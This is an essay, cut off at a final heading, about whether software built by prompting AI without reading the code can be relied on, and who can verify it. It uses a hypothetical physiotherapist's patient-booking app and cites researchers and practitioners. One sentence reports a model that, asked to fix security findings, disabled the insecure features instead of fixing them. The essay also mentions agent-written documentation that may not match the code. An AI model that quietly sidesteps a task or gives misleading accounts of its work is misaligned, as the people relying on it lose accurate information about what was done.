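# Whether vibe-coded software can be relied on, and who can verify that it is fit for purpose

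## What vibe coding is and what it means to rely on software

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI system in ordinary language what to build, trying out the result and asking for changes, without reading the code. The AI system is a large language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to written requests. Vibe coding lets people with no programming training make a working website or business tool in an afternoon. It is much harder to determine whether they or anyone else can depend on that tool. Programmers, researchers and the companies that sell these systems disagree about this and about who is able to find out.

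Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described it as coding in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the model proposed without reading it. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back to the model without comment. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. Karpathy thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but much of what people now call vibe coding goes well beyond such projects.

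Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, called the attitude in the post "material disengagement", meaning that the programmer stops working directly with code, the material of the craft, and instead directs a machine that does. They watched about eight and a half hours of recorded vibe coding sessions and found that the disengagement was partial, since the programmers still skimmed the code and sometimes edited it by hand. Everyone in the recordings could program, so the study gives no evidence about people who can't read code.

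Martin Fowler, a long-standing writer on software development, keeps to the core of Karpathy's definition in *Vibe Coding* (2026). He describes vibe coding as prompting a model, trying the result and prompting again, without looking at any of the code. Other people use the term more loosely. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 publications in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and needed two definitions to cover them. Their minimum definition requires only that a person state what they want in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. Their strict definition adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. Vibe coding in the strict sense makes reliance a problem, because the person has watched the program run but lacks the grounds for trust that come from reading and understanding its code.

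Many professionals now also let models write all their code, usually through coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and change code over many steps by themselves. Fowler calls this agentic programming and wants to keep it distinct from vibe coding, because these programmers review the code and care how it is organised. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, made the same distinction in *Vibe engineering* (2025), but based it on responsibility. He used the term for the work of experienced engineers who stay "accountable for the software they produce", and later noted that "agentic engineering" was becoming the usual name. Both practices may use the same model and tools, but in agentic engineering a person who can read the code is responsible for the result.

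### A booking app for 400 patients

In a hypothetical case, a physiotherapist who runs a small practice and cannot program wants to stop taking bookings by phone. Browser-based platforms such as Lovable and Replit combine a chat window, a code editor and a running copy of the app, and *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes them as the more beginner-friendly way to start. The physiotherapist asks one of them for a booking app, and a booking page appears some minutes later. The physiotherapist makes a few trial appointments, asks for larger buttons and a text-message reminder, and publishes the app. It soon holds the treatment notes and phone numbers of 400 patients. Patients use it to book and move appointments, and the physiotherapist opens it each morning to see who is coming and what the notes record about each injury.

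The booking page runs on code, written instructions that the computer carries out, and the physiotherapist has seen none of it. The app keeps its records in a database, an organised store with, say, separate tables for patients, appointments and notes. Rules in the code or the database's settings determine who can read which records.

A test runs the software on a chosen case and compares the result with what should happen. For example, a tester might book the same half-hour twice to see whether the app refuses the second booking. Programmers usually write tests as small programs so that a computer can repeat hundreds of them after every change, because a change in one place can break something elsewhere. NASA's *List of Terms*, a glossary for its software engineers, defines regression testing as retesting to verify that modifications "have not caused unintended effects".

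In a code review, someone other than the author examines the code before anyone uses it. Deployment means making the software available to its real users. Willison advises sending new work first to a preview environment, a private copy where mistakes harm nobody. The physiotherapist deployed the software by clicking a button. Nobody had reviewed the code, and the only tests were a few trial appointments.

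### How many people build this way

The largest figures come from companies that sell the tools. In August 2026, Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reported more than 60 million projects on its platform since November 2024 and over 900 million visits a month to apps built there. Two months earlier, Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reported that 80% of its builders described their roles as non-technical and that nearly two-thirds worked outside the technology industry, some of them in healthcare. A project can be an experiment that its maker dropped after ten minutes, so 60 million is not a count of programs in use. The August figures average about 15 visits a month per project, and most projects probably get far fewer. Still, 900 million visits a month is a lot of public contact with this kind of software.

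OpenAI's figures for Codex, its coding agent, are easier to misread. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them office and other knowledge workers who are not developers. Later that month, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the number of non-developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025 among individual accounts and 189-fold among organisational ones. These growth figures don't measure the rise of amateur programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind them, explains that an automated classifier sorted users by what they mostly asked for. Someone who asks for memos and spreadsheets counts as a non-developer whatever their training, while a physiotherapist who spends a month building a booking app would probably count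 as a developer. A smaller but more relevant finding from the same research is that over a quarter of what OpenAI's own business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, though OpenAI's staff are hardly typical office workers.

Two surveys from May 2026, both backed by sellers of AI building tools, give limited evidence of who builds software with AI and how common it is. Zapier, which sells automation software, commissioned a survey of 818 US workers who had built a tool for work with AI in the past year. According to KRDO's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, an article that Zapier produced, 34% of them had neither taken college courses in programming nor worked as a developer. Of that group, roughly 280 people, 56% were building for customers or the general public, and 54% said that most or all of their tools were still in use. The survey included only people who had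 already built something, so it cannot show how common building is. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics* reports that, of 1,000 US adults surveyed, 57% had heard of vibe coding and 13% had tried it. The app builder Base44 sponsored that survey. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members are likely to be more at ease with computers than most people, so the 13% figure may be too high.

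Vibe-coded applications are overwhelmingly web applications, which made up about 96% of those examined in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). About 11% of the applications examined were publicly deployed, as the booking app would be.

### Using software and relying on it

To rely on software is to act on it in such a way that someone is harmed if it is wrong. On Sunday evening the physiotherapist tests the new app with made-up names. This is use but not yet reliance, because a mistake would harm no one. On Monday the app replaces the paper diary. The code is the same, but now a lost booking means a patient at a locked door, and a note attached to the wrong name could mean the wrong exercise for someone just out of surgery. The patients now rely on the app as well, with less choice in the matter, and a leak would harm even a patient who has never opened it.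 Reliance can also grow without anyone deciding on it, as when an app starts as a backup to the diary and after a few weeks nobody keeps the diary.

Checking software gives people grounds to rely on it, and engineers distinguish two kinds of checking. Under the standard from IEEE, a professional association, verification determines whether the products of an activity conform to its requirements, while validation determines whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs (IEEE, 2016). NASA's *Software Assurance Definitions* describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing". Verification therefore needs a specification, a statement of what the software must and must not do. Validation can reveal faults in that specification.

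*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software used Google's tool to build an app for managing school trips. The teacher wrote most of a long, detailed specification in Romanian, and the teacher's co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. The tool built the app in about 7 minutes, and the two then spent more than 24 hours testing it.

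The specification limited the app to pupils born after 2013 and at least six years old when they enrolled. The finished app applied the birth-year limit when a user picked a date from the calendar, but it accepted any date typed by hand, including future dates. This is a failure of verification, because the app broke a written rule. The researchers had deliberately left out any rule against entering the same trip twice, to see whether the tool would add one. It did not, and the app accepted two identical trips by one class to the same place on the same day. Here the app met its written specification but failed validation, because schools don't want the same trip counted twice.

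Few people who vibe code write anything as thorough as the teacher's document. The physiotherapist's specification is whatever they typed into the chat window, and a request for online patient booking doesn't specify who must not be able to read the notes. But the physiotherapist knows better than any engineer what the practice needs, and can judge whether what appears on the screen meets those needs.

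Software is fit for purpose when it is good enough, safe enough and secure enough for a stated use by stated people. Without a stated use and stated people, there is nothing to check the software against. NASA's definition of validation refers to "a specific intended use". *Usability*, an entry in the terminology of the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces a similar definition from the international standards body ISO, which requires "specified users", "specified goals" and "a specified context of use". The booking app might be fit for planning the physiotherapist's own day on one laptop, with initials in place of names, but unfit to hold the medical notes of 400 people on the open internet. Software can also stop being fit without any change to the code, for example when the practice takes on a colleague and two people start booking at the same moment, which nobody has tested.

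Fowler's advice on vibe coding is a judgement of this sort, with the use and the users both named. He thinks it best for disposable software that only its author uses, or a close group who understand and accept the risks. The 400 patients are not such a group. (The law has its own meanings for fitness for purpose, which matter once something has gone wrong and someone has to pay.)

### Faults that show and faults that do not

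One table in the school-trips app had its headings shifted a column to the left, so the figures were under the wrong headings. Mancas and Mancas remark that no user would accept this. Users don't need to know any programming to object to a fault like this or a broken button. Vibe coding handles such faults reasonably well because the user tries the software after each request and can include any fault they notice in the next one.

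Other faults in the same app gave no such signal. Anyone who used the calendar would not see the gap in the date rules. When the testers corrected a pupil's date of birth, the app kept showing the old age, which looked plausible. The teacher tested how the app behaved while the computer scientist examined the database, so it seems that a non-programmer can find some hidden faults, given a written list of rules and many hours.

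Azad and Chugh (2026), in *‘Vibe coding’ is fun and easy, but there’s a major catch*, imagine a household budget app that opens, records purchases and adds up the spending, so it seems fine. It might still get a total wrong in some situations, or store the family's finances where other people can access them. The second fault is harder to notice. Someone who checks the sum by hand on a day when the total is wrong will catch the error, but nothing on the screen shows that the database is open. The physiotherapist's booking page would look and work exactly as it does now even if a stranger could download all 400 patients' notes. Engineers use the word "vulnerability" for a fault that lets someone do or see what they should not, and even prolonged ordinary use may never reveal one.

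A good record also does not carry over safely from one version of an app to the next. Fowler warns that a model's errors "may not be manifest to the user", and that asking a model to improve one feature can introduce errors in unrelated parts of the code. Suppose the physiotherapist, after three months without trouble, asks for a waiting list. The model may also rewrite the code that controls who can read the notes, and the physiotherapist, who tries out the waiting list and finds that it works, has no reason to check anything else.

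## The view that nobody should rely on code they cannot check

The physiotherapist tried the booking app, saw that it worked and put it into use. On the strictest view of vibe coding this was a mistake even if the app happens to have no faults, because the physiotherapist had no way to find out. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, defended a version of this view. Kemper, a lawyer who studies technology and security, argued that people who never deal with the code cannot assess its quality, let alone guarantee it, and that "the only path to secure software runs through manual review". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

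1. A working demonstration shows only how the software behaves in the cases someone has tried.
2. Serious faults often lie outside those cases.
3. Someone who cannot read code can neither find those faults nor judge a claim that there are none.
4. So that person has no good grounds for relying on the software.

Few people would dispute that a demonstration is limited evidence that software works. Booking five trial appointments on one phone shows only that the app took those five bookings. Well-chosen tests show more, but they still cover only some of the possible cases.

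Serious faults can also lie elsewhere, though how often they do is an empirical question. Kemper gives the example of packages, the ready-made components that programs borrow from public collections. Models sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, and they tend to invent the same names repeatedly. An attacker can register one of those names and put malicious code under it. Any app that then installs the package will run the attacker's code, and trial appointments may never reveal it. Kemper was describing the models of 2025, and newer ones may invent fewer names.

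The claim about people who cannot read code needs a small qualification, since the Bucharest teacher did help to find some hidden faults in the school-trips app. It is harder for such people to judge a model's assurance that the software is safe. If the physiotherapist asks whether the treatment notes are safe, the model will probably list protections, and the physiotherapist would have to know what those protections do and whether the code contains them. Paperwork does not help much, because a coding agent can also write the technical documentation and the risk assessment. Kemper points out that these may look correct and bear no relation to the program.

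The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also needs the premise that people have good grounds for relying on software only if they can themselves find its faults or judge claims about those faults. Most of the serious disagreement is about this unstated premise.

### Tidy code as a sign of care

People who don't read a program's code have often looked for signs that somebody took care over it. They could look in the project's repository, which holds the code and a record of every change. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, recalls that a repository with a hundred recorded changes, a good introductory document and automated tests used to make him fairly sure that its author had been careful. He can now produce one in half an hour, with tests for every line. It looks identical to a project that somebody laboured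 over and may be as good, but Willison says he can't tell by looking, even when the project is his own.

The old signs worked because they were tedious to produce. A programmer who wrote three hundred tests by hand had to think of three hundred things that might go wrong. Tests that a model writes on request still run and may still catch mistakes, but they are no longer evidence that anyone thought about the program. A knowledgeable friend who spent five minutes looking through the physiotherapist's repository would therefore be less help than before.

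Willison now looks for evidence that software has been used. He would much rather have a vibe-coded tool that its maker has used every day for two weeks than one that its maker has hardly run. He thinks large companies reason the same way when they refuse to buy a customer database until two other giant firms have used it for six months. This test is sensible but limited, because two weeks of daily use would expose a broken reminder, but the maker could easily fail to notice an open database.

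### What a program's builders know

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world. He thought that even a complete and well-documented program leaves this understanding out. He called it a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of the booking app could say which part of the code deals with a cancelled appointment, why that part is as it is, and where a waiting list would fit.

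Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group built it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the original builders. In several major cases, they still proposed additions that would have wrecked the simplicity of the existing structure. These additions ignored what the structure could already do, although the documentation discussed this at length. The original builders saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original builders' advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

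Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. In Naur's terms, the booking app was never alive, because the physiotherapist knows the practice, which is half of the theory, but cannot connect that knowledge to the code.

Perhaps the coding agent has the other half. It can explain the code, justify it and change it, which is most of what Naur asked of a programmer. Naur believed that only human beings could have such understanding, because nobody could reduce it to rules. But developers don't build language models by writing down such rules. A more practical doubt is how long the agent's understanding lasts. Willison quotes Jacob Sansbury, whose company has agents develop the online game Spawn largely by themselves, as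 saying that an agent "can only keep a few hours of work in its head". When the physiotherapist comes back after three months to ask for a waiting list, the agent has to work out the program again from its code.

Naur held that nobody could recover a program's theory from the documentation alone. That looks too strong for a small booking app, which a current agent can read in full. His evidence was only a couple of cases involving large systems, drawn from his own experience or that of people he knew. His milder warning, that a reconstructed theory may differ from the original and conflict with the code, is harder to dismiss. He also recommended discarding a dead program and writing a new one, which is much easier to do now than it was in 1985. The physiotherapist could have a replacement by the evening, but nobody would understand the new program either, and 400 patients' records would have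 to be moved into it.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described several attempts to rewrite it with coding agents. In a post that Willison quoted in November 2026, Stenberg reported that the agents had turned 185,000 lines of code in the language C into 340,000 lines in Rust. In the same period of just over three weeks, curl's own developers fixed a little over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites has those fixes. The case shows how much of curl's reliability comes from people who keep working on it. It doesn't show that the rewrites are bad, since agents could presumably copy the fixes too.

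### The bank's app

Hardly anyone who uses a bank's app has seen its code, and few customers could understand it if they had. Professional programmers are in much the same position with most of the software they use. If the physiotherapist has no grounds for relying on the booking app, then the bank's customers have no grounds for relying on theirs. That is very hard to believe, so the argument must contain a mistake, most likely the unstated premise that people must be able to judge software for themselves.

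The philosopher John Hardwig rejected this premise for beliefs in general. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something simply by having good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the person has not looked into the matter, could not do so, and would not understand the evidence. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that support relativity physics, yet he thought it rational to believe that the theory is correct. If such beliefs were not rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each could examine a smaller share of what was known.

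Hardwig went further and argued that thinking for oneself can be irrational. A patient who reads up on an illness and makes their own diagnosis will usually do worse than one who accepts the doctor's. By the same reasoning, the physiotherapist should not spend a weekend learning some programming and then declare the app safe.

But Hardwig defends trust only where a chain of people who each rely on the next ends with someone who has the evidence. The layperson also needs some reason to think that this expert has done the necessary work. Hardwig says that "rational deference becomes impossible" where a layperson cannot find out who the experts are.

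Defenders of the strict view can reply that the bank's customers, though they have never met its programmers, have reason to believe that such people exist, that they examined the code, and that the bank would suffer if the app lost people's money. Millions of other customers also use the app and complain when it fails. Willison describes the same kind of trust inside a large company. If another team hands over a service for resizing images, he reads the instructions and starts using it, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. He trusts the team because it is accountable for its work and has a reputation to protect, whereas Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "does not have a professional reputation", he writes.

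The booking app has none of this. Its only user made it yesterday, and nobody has examined the code. If the physiotherapist trusts it on the agent's assurance, the chain stops at the agent, and there is no reason to think that the agent checked anything. The patients see a booking page that belongs to a health professional and assume that somebody competent has looked it over. Nobody has, but Hardwig allows that a layperson can have good reasons for trust even when the supposed expert has none, so the patients are not being foolish.

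The reply does mean that the strict view needs an exception. People may rely on code they cannot check if someone competent has checked it and they have reason to think so, but the booking app still does not meet those conditions.

A bank is an easy case, though. Kemper concedes that customers cannot fully assess a product's security, that many of them care more about other features, and that software companies have often found ways to limit their liability. Clinics that buy booking software from a small firm may think it has had much more scrutiny than it has. For such products, the gap between bought and vibe-coded software could be quite narrow.

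### A model with a track record

Coding agents have written a great deal of software that works. In Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, the podcast interview behind the May essay, Willison says agents improved in November 2025 and then produced working code about nine times out of ten. He expects Claude Code to do simple, familiar jobs correctly every time. If a team's record of good work is a reason to trust it, perhaps a model's record is too, even if nobody can hold the model to account.

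The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) replied to Hardwig in *Experts* that lay trust need not be blind, and suggested that an expert's record of past success may be the best evidence a novice can get. But the novice must be able to tell which past answers were right. This is possible when anyone can later check a prediction that only an expert could have made. For example, laypeople cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

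The physiotherapist can watch reminders arrive and bookings appear, and after a few months has a real record of the model's work on features like these. But if strangers can open the treatment notes, the physiotherapist may see no sign of it for years, just as if the notes were secure. The record is therefore little evidence about the faults that matter most.

Goldman offers a way round this, because proven experts can appraise others on a novice's behalf. Suppose security researchers inspected thousands of apps written by the same model and found that one in ten thousand exposed its users' records. The physiotherapist would then have decent grounds for relying on the app without reading its code, and the strict view would be wrong about this app. If the researchers found one in five, the same reasoning would justify taking the app down. So the reply holds against a model's track record only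 if that record is poor or unknown on hidden faults.

Even a good record with one model may not carry over to another. In the Heavybit interview, Willison wonders how long it will take him to trust a new version of Claude after getting used to the old one. Sansbury's team found that one model could develop Spawn by itself, while another, asked to apply fixes from a security review, switched off all the insecure features instead of fixing them.

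Asking a second model whether the app is safe seems an obvious precaution. Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement of this kind adds anything. Let H be the claim that the notes are private, and let X and Y stand for the first and second model's endorsement of it. The strength of the combined evidence is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = (P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H))

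The final fraction shows how much the second endorsement adds. If the second model is as likely to agree with the first when the notes are exposed as when they are private, the fraction equals 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. As an invented example, suppose each model endorses 90% of safe apps and 45% of unsafe ones. One endorsement doubles the odds that the app is safe. Two independent endorsements quadruple them, but if the second model always agrees with the first, the odds stay doubled. The physiotherapist cannot tell which case applies.

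An experienced programmer can be more selective about when to rely on a model's record. Willison told Heavybit that he still reviews any code close to security, and that recognising such code takes years to learn.

### When nothing goes wrong

Willison (2025) suspected in October of that year that working well with agents meant developing a sense of when not to review each line closely, and called this "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line, even of production code that real users depend on. He felt guilty about this and asked whether it was responsible to use code he had not fully reviewed. In the same essay, he still called it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people, but made an exception for personal tools whose bugs hurt only their maker.

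His worry is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. People skip a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and skipping it gradually becomes normal. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier shuttle flights had damaged rocket seals, and NASA had come to treat the damage as acceptable. Willison (2025) discussed an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI systems that act on a model's output without human oversight. Rehberger says organisations take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. Willison now sees the same danger in unread code, since every correct result makes him more likely to trust the model at the wrong moment.

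Some of that growing trust is reasonable, because repeated success is evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. A model that makes a serious mistake in 3% of tasks still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without one. The chance of a run that appears flawless is higher if some mistakes go unnoticed.

By August, Willison (2026) was arguing that reading every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change, and that the important skill was verifying changes confidently by whatever means worked. Members of the Claude Code team made a similar point in October, in a passage Willison quoted. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automated, would catch it. This may be an improvement on line-by-line reading, or it may be the drift Willison warned about in May. His posts include no count of the faults in code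 he left unread, so we can't tell from them which it is. Either way, choosing the right check takes knowledge that the physiotherapist lacks, and in September Willison wrote that agents make software engineering harder.

In October Willison gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for an add-on to a database program, and Claude Code spent more than 12 hours on it. He judged that reviewing the resulting code was "not remotely feasible" and that even following the documentation would take significant work. The program appeared to be complete and working, but he was not sure what to do with it.

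## The view that reliance should depend on what is at stake

Many people hold that the checking a program needs depends on how much harm a fault could do, who would suffer it and whether anyone could undo it. They find the strict view unreasonable because it applies the same test to a holiday packing list as to 400 people's treatment notes, though a fault in the packing list would only leave its maker without a toothbrush. On their view, people may rely on a good deal of code that nobody has read.

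### What people would use instead

*Vibe coding for clinicians* describes a "long tail" of software needs in medicine that are too small or too particular for a company to build a product around. For example, some patients need regular injections into the eye. Doctors adjust the gap between injections from 4 to 16 weeks, and patients often come late, so someone has to work out how long it has been since the last one. Counting weeks on a calendar is slow and easy to get wrong in a busy clinic. A clinician vibe coded a page that does the subtraction in under fifteen minutes, and it saves about 30 seconds per patient. A hospital would probably not pay a programmer to build it. The clinician checked the code, but anyone with a calendar could have caught a wrong answer.

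Where people do have software for such jobs, it is often a spreadsheet that someone in the office made. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reviewed audits of working spreadsheets, and the more recent audits, which mostly used better methods, found errors in at least 86% of the files. Spreadsheets also leak data. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 publicly reported failures and attributed 12 of them to hidden data. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals published spreadsheets containing hidden personal data about thousands of staff and left them online for ten months. Hidden rows in a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the British government then ran a secret resettlement programme for those in danger.

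If the physiotherapist would otherwise keep bookings and notes in a spreadsheet and email it to a receptionist, it is fair to compare the app with that spreadsheet, not with a bank's app, because the practice was never going to have software like a bank's.

The comparison does not always favour the app. A collection of disasters gives no failure rate, and a spreadsheet on one laptop usually reaches strangers only if somebody sends it out, while the booking page is on the internet from its first day. The alternative to the app may also be something better than a spreadsheet. Willison quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who decided after five months that he would rather pay "professionally managed software companies" to build with AI than vibe code for himself. The Bucharest teacher could call on the computer scientist who had made all the teacher's earlier apps. Mancas and Mancas report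 that this computer scientist built a rival version of the school-trips app in about 4 hours. So the argument from alternatives works best for odd jobs like the injection calculator and is weaker for online booking, which plenty of companies sell.

### What the builder knows, and what most faults cost

The physiotherapist knows the practice better than a hired programmer would, and much of that knowledge is hard to explain. When writing a brief, the physiotherapist might not mention that a first visit takes 45 minutes or that nobody should book over the Thursday home visits, but would notice a wrong slot length on the screen.

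Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, argued that nobody should need a computer science degree to automate the tedious tasks in their life. People without training seem to value vibe coding for this reason. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, a third of them non-developers. Non-developers typically strongly agreed that it let them build software they could not have built otherwise, while professionals were typically neutral. About 65% of the non-developers vibe coded as a hobby and 56% for personal projects, compared with 28% for work, so much of what they make probably has low stakes. Non-developers were also the only group in which some people said they never check the code before using it.

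Most errors in such tools may do little harm. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) measured how much correcting each error changed the results of 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations. Many corrections changed little or nothing, and devastating errors were rare. The paper offers these findings only as hypotheses, but they would help to explain how organisations have got by for decades with so many faulty spreadsheets.

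Many faults in the booking app would do little harm. The physiotherapist might have to apologize for a double booking, and a late reminder might make a patient miss an appointment. The physiotherapist can notice both faults and ask for a fix. But if a stranger copies a treatment note, no fix can make it private again.

How much a fault matters also depends on what people do with the software. In Snyder County, Pennsylvania, a spreadsheet error led to the discovery of about $330,000 of unexpected revenue, which eased a budget shortfall. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks group. Thorne and Collins conclude that organisations should scrutinise a spreadsheet according to the importance of the decision it supports, whatever the spreadsheet's size.

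### Where to draw the line

Fowler and Willison both think that whether vibe coding is acceptable should depend on the stakes, but Fowler considers whether the users accept the risks, while Willison considers who could get hurt. Suppose three colleagues share a rota app and know that it might be wrong. Under Fowler's rule they can vibe code it, but under Willison's they can't, because a bug could hurt someone other than the person who made the app.

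Suppose the physiotherapist keeps treatment notes in a vibe-coded tool that nobody else uses. The tool passes Fowler's test as he words it, because its only user accepts the risk, although Fowler also warns about software with access to sensitive information. It fails Willison's test because a leak would hurt the patients. Willison's test seems better here, since the people with the most to lose may never use the software.

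A tool that only its maker uses can still be expensive. In his 2025 essay, Willison mentioned people who vibe coded a feature that called a paid online service, didn't set a spending limit, and ran up thousands of dollars in charges. He told beginners to watch for such charges, to be careful with passwords and similar secrets, and to look out for private data that might leave their machine.

The framework in *Vibe coding for clinicians* sorts tools into three tiers by their audience and use:

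- **Tier 1** covers tools for the maker's own use that involve no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions. The maker's own testing and judgement, with some basic notes, are enough.
- **Tier 2** covers administrative tools for a team, such as a department's scheduling tool. A second person should review the logic, a named person should maintain the tool, and the IT department should know about it.
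- **Tier 3** covers anything that patients use, that handles identifiable data or that could directly influence clinical decisions. It needs formal validation and a review by the institution before real use, and some of these tools may legally count as medical devices.

For Tier 3, the clinicians strongly recommend help from a professional developer, and they list it as a requirement for validation in their summary table. They warn against vibe coding high-stakes medical devices, or anything whose failure could harm patients, without technical knowledge or input.

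The tier definitions are harder to apply to real tools than they look. The clinicians put the injection calculator in Tier 1, which seems too lenient, since doctors use its answer when they decide on the next injection. The booking app belongs in Tier 3, although it sounds like a scheduling tool, because patients use it and it holds their notes. The framework suits a hospital with an IT department, but a one-person practice like the physiotherapist's would have to find and pay an outsider to review the app.

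### The sum for the booking app

An invented calculation shows what weighing the stakes involves. Suppose the app saves the physiotherapist £2,000 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 3% chance that it exposes all 400 patients' records, and that exposure does each patient £250 worth of harm on average. The expected harm per year is:

0.03 × 400 × £250 = £3,000

The app therefore does £1,000 more harm than good each year. The physiotherapist's own accounts show a gain of £2,000, because the £3,000 falls on the patients, at £7.50 each. The accounts look right because nothing leaks in 97 years out of 100. An owner who honestly weighs costs against benefits, but counts only those that reach the practice, will keep the app. Patients also benefit from being able to book at midnight. Nobody has asked them how much they value this, but if each valued it at £2.50 a year, the total benefits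 would equal the harm.

The answer also depends heavily on the 3% yearly chance of a leak. A leak would do 400 × £250 = £100,000 of harm, so the app breaks even when the yearly chance is £2,000 / £100,000, or 2%. At 1% the app is £1,000 ahead, and at 10% it is £8,000 behind. The physiotherapist cannot tell which figure is closest. Experience hardly helps, because ten years would pass without a leak about 74% of the time if the yearly chance were 3%, and about 90% if it were 1%. Measured fault rates for similar apps could narrow the range, but they would not show whether this app has the fault.

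The calculation should also include the risk of the alternative. If the practice's old spreadsheet already had a 2% yearly chance of an equally bad leak, the app adds only one percentage point, or £1,000 of expected harm a year, and is worth having. But the spreadsheet's risk is as hard to estimate as the app's.

The physiotherapist has much more control over the harm a leak would do. Suppose the treatment notes stay on paper and the app holds only names and phone numbers, so that a leak does £10 of harm to each patient instead of £250. The total harm from a leak falls to £4,000, and the app breaks even at a 50% yearly chance of a leak, so a very rough guess about the code is good enough. Someone who can't read code can make this change. The patients still bear a risk so that someone else can save money, and the physiotherapist ought to tell them about it.

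### Tools that outgrow their limits

Grading software by its stakes is difficult because the stakes change, often without anyone deciding that they should. The school-trips app was specified for a single user. Mancas and Mancas then published it online, in about 3 minutes, so that several people could test it at once. This was harmless because the app came with demonstration data, but a clinic could publish real records just as quickly.

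Prototypes also tend to look finished before they are. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe building a code-analysis tool that seemed ready to demonstrate almost immediately. When its results did not display correctly, they asked the AI assistant for fixes, but each attempt added hundreds of lines of code without fixing the main fault. They eventually read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between the tool's interface and its back end. They still recommend vibe coding for mock-ups, proofs of concept and internal tools. Internal tools, however, are the most likely of these to spread from one person to a whole department.

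*35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that researchers had found more than 35,000 apps built with the AI system Grok that anyone could open without logging in. Some exposed patient records or employees' credentials. Many of the others may have been public on purpose, so the number of leaks may be much lower than the total.

Spreadsheets have drifted in this way for decades. Thorne and Collins describe an Australian racecourse where staff knew that a spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After those staff left, the 2026 Hobart Cup was run about 37 metres short. The Williams Formula One team, by contrast, recognised that its car-building process had come to depend on a 20,000-cell workbook and replaced the workbook with engineered systems in 2025.

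Supporters of grading by stakes reply that limits on a tool's users, data and permissions can keep the stakes from rising above the level at which it was graded. Willison thinks beginners should start in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do. His example in 2025 was Claude Artifacts, where a program could load only approved components and could not contact other websites. A tool built there could not grow into the physiotherapist's app, because text-message reminders need an outside service. The builder would have to move the tool elsewhere, and might stop to think first. Willison also advises people to ask someone more experienced before sharing anything they have vibe coded.

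*Vibe coding for clinicians* treats a move between tiers as a checkpoint. For example, an eye-drop calendar for cataract patients began as a hackathon entry and is now moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Its makers plan quality checks and a review of how it handles information before they try it in real surgical care. Unlike a sandbox, this approach depends on makers noticing that their tool has changed tier and acting on it.

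Experience with spreadsheets gives some reason to prefer built-in limits to advice. In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator told public bodies to stop releasing original spreadsheets in reply to freedom of information requests, but Thorne and Collins list several similar leaks since then.

There is almost no evidence for or against this view in the case of vibe-coded software. Siddeeq and colleagues, whose review covers publications up to 9 September 2026, found no source that had tested a rule for promoting a prototype to production, a scheme for governing software by its level of risk, or separate requirements for people who are not professional developers. Twenty sources offered guidance on when to avoid vibe coding, but none had evaluated that guidance. The review counted 38 evaluations of safeguards, and nearly all of them examined testing or human review. Only one examined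 sandboxing, with a favourable result.

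## The view that machines can do the checking

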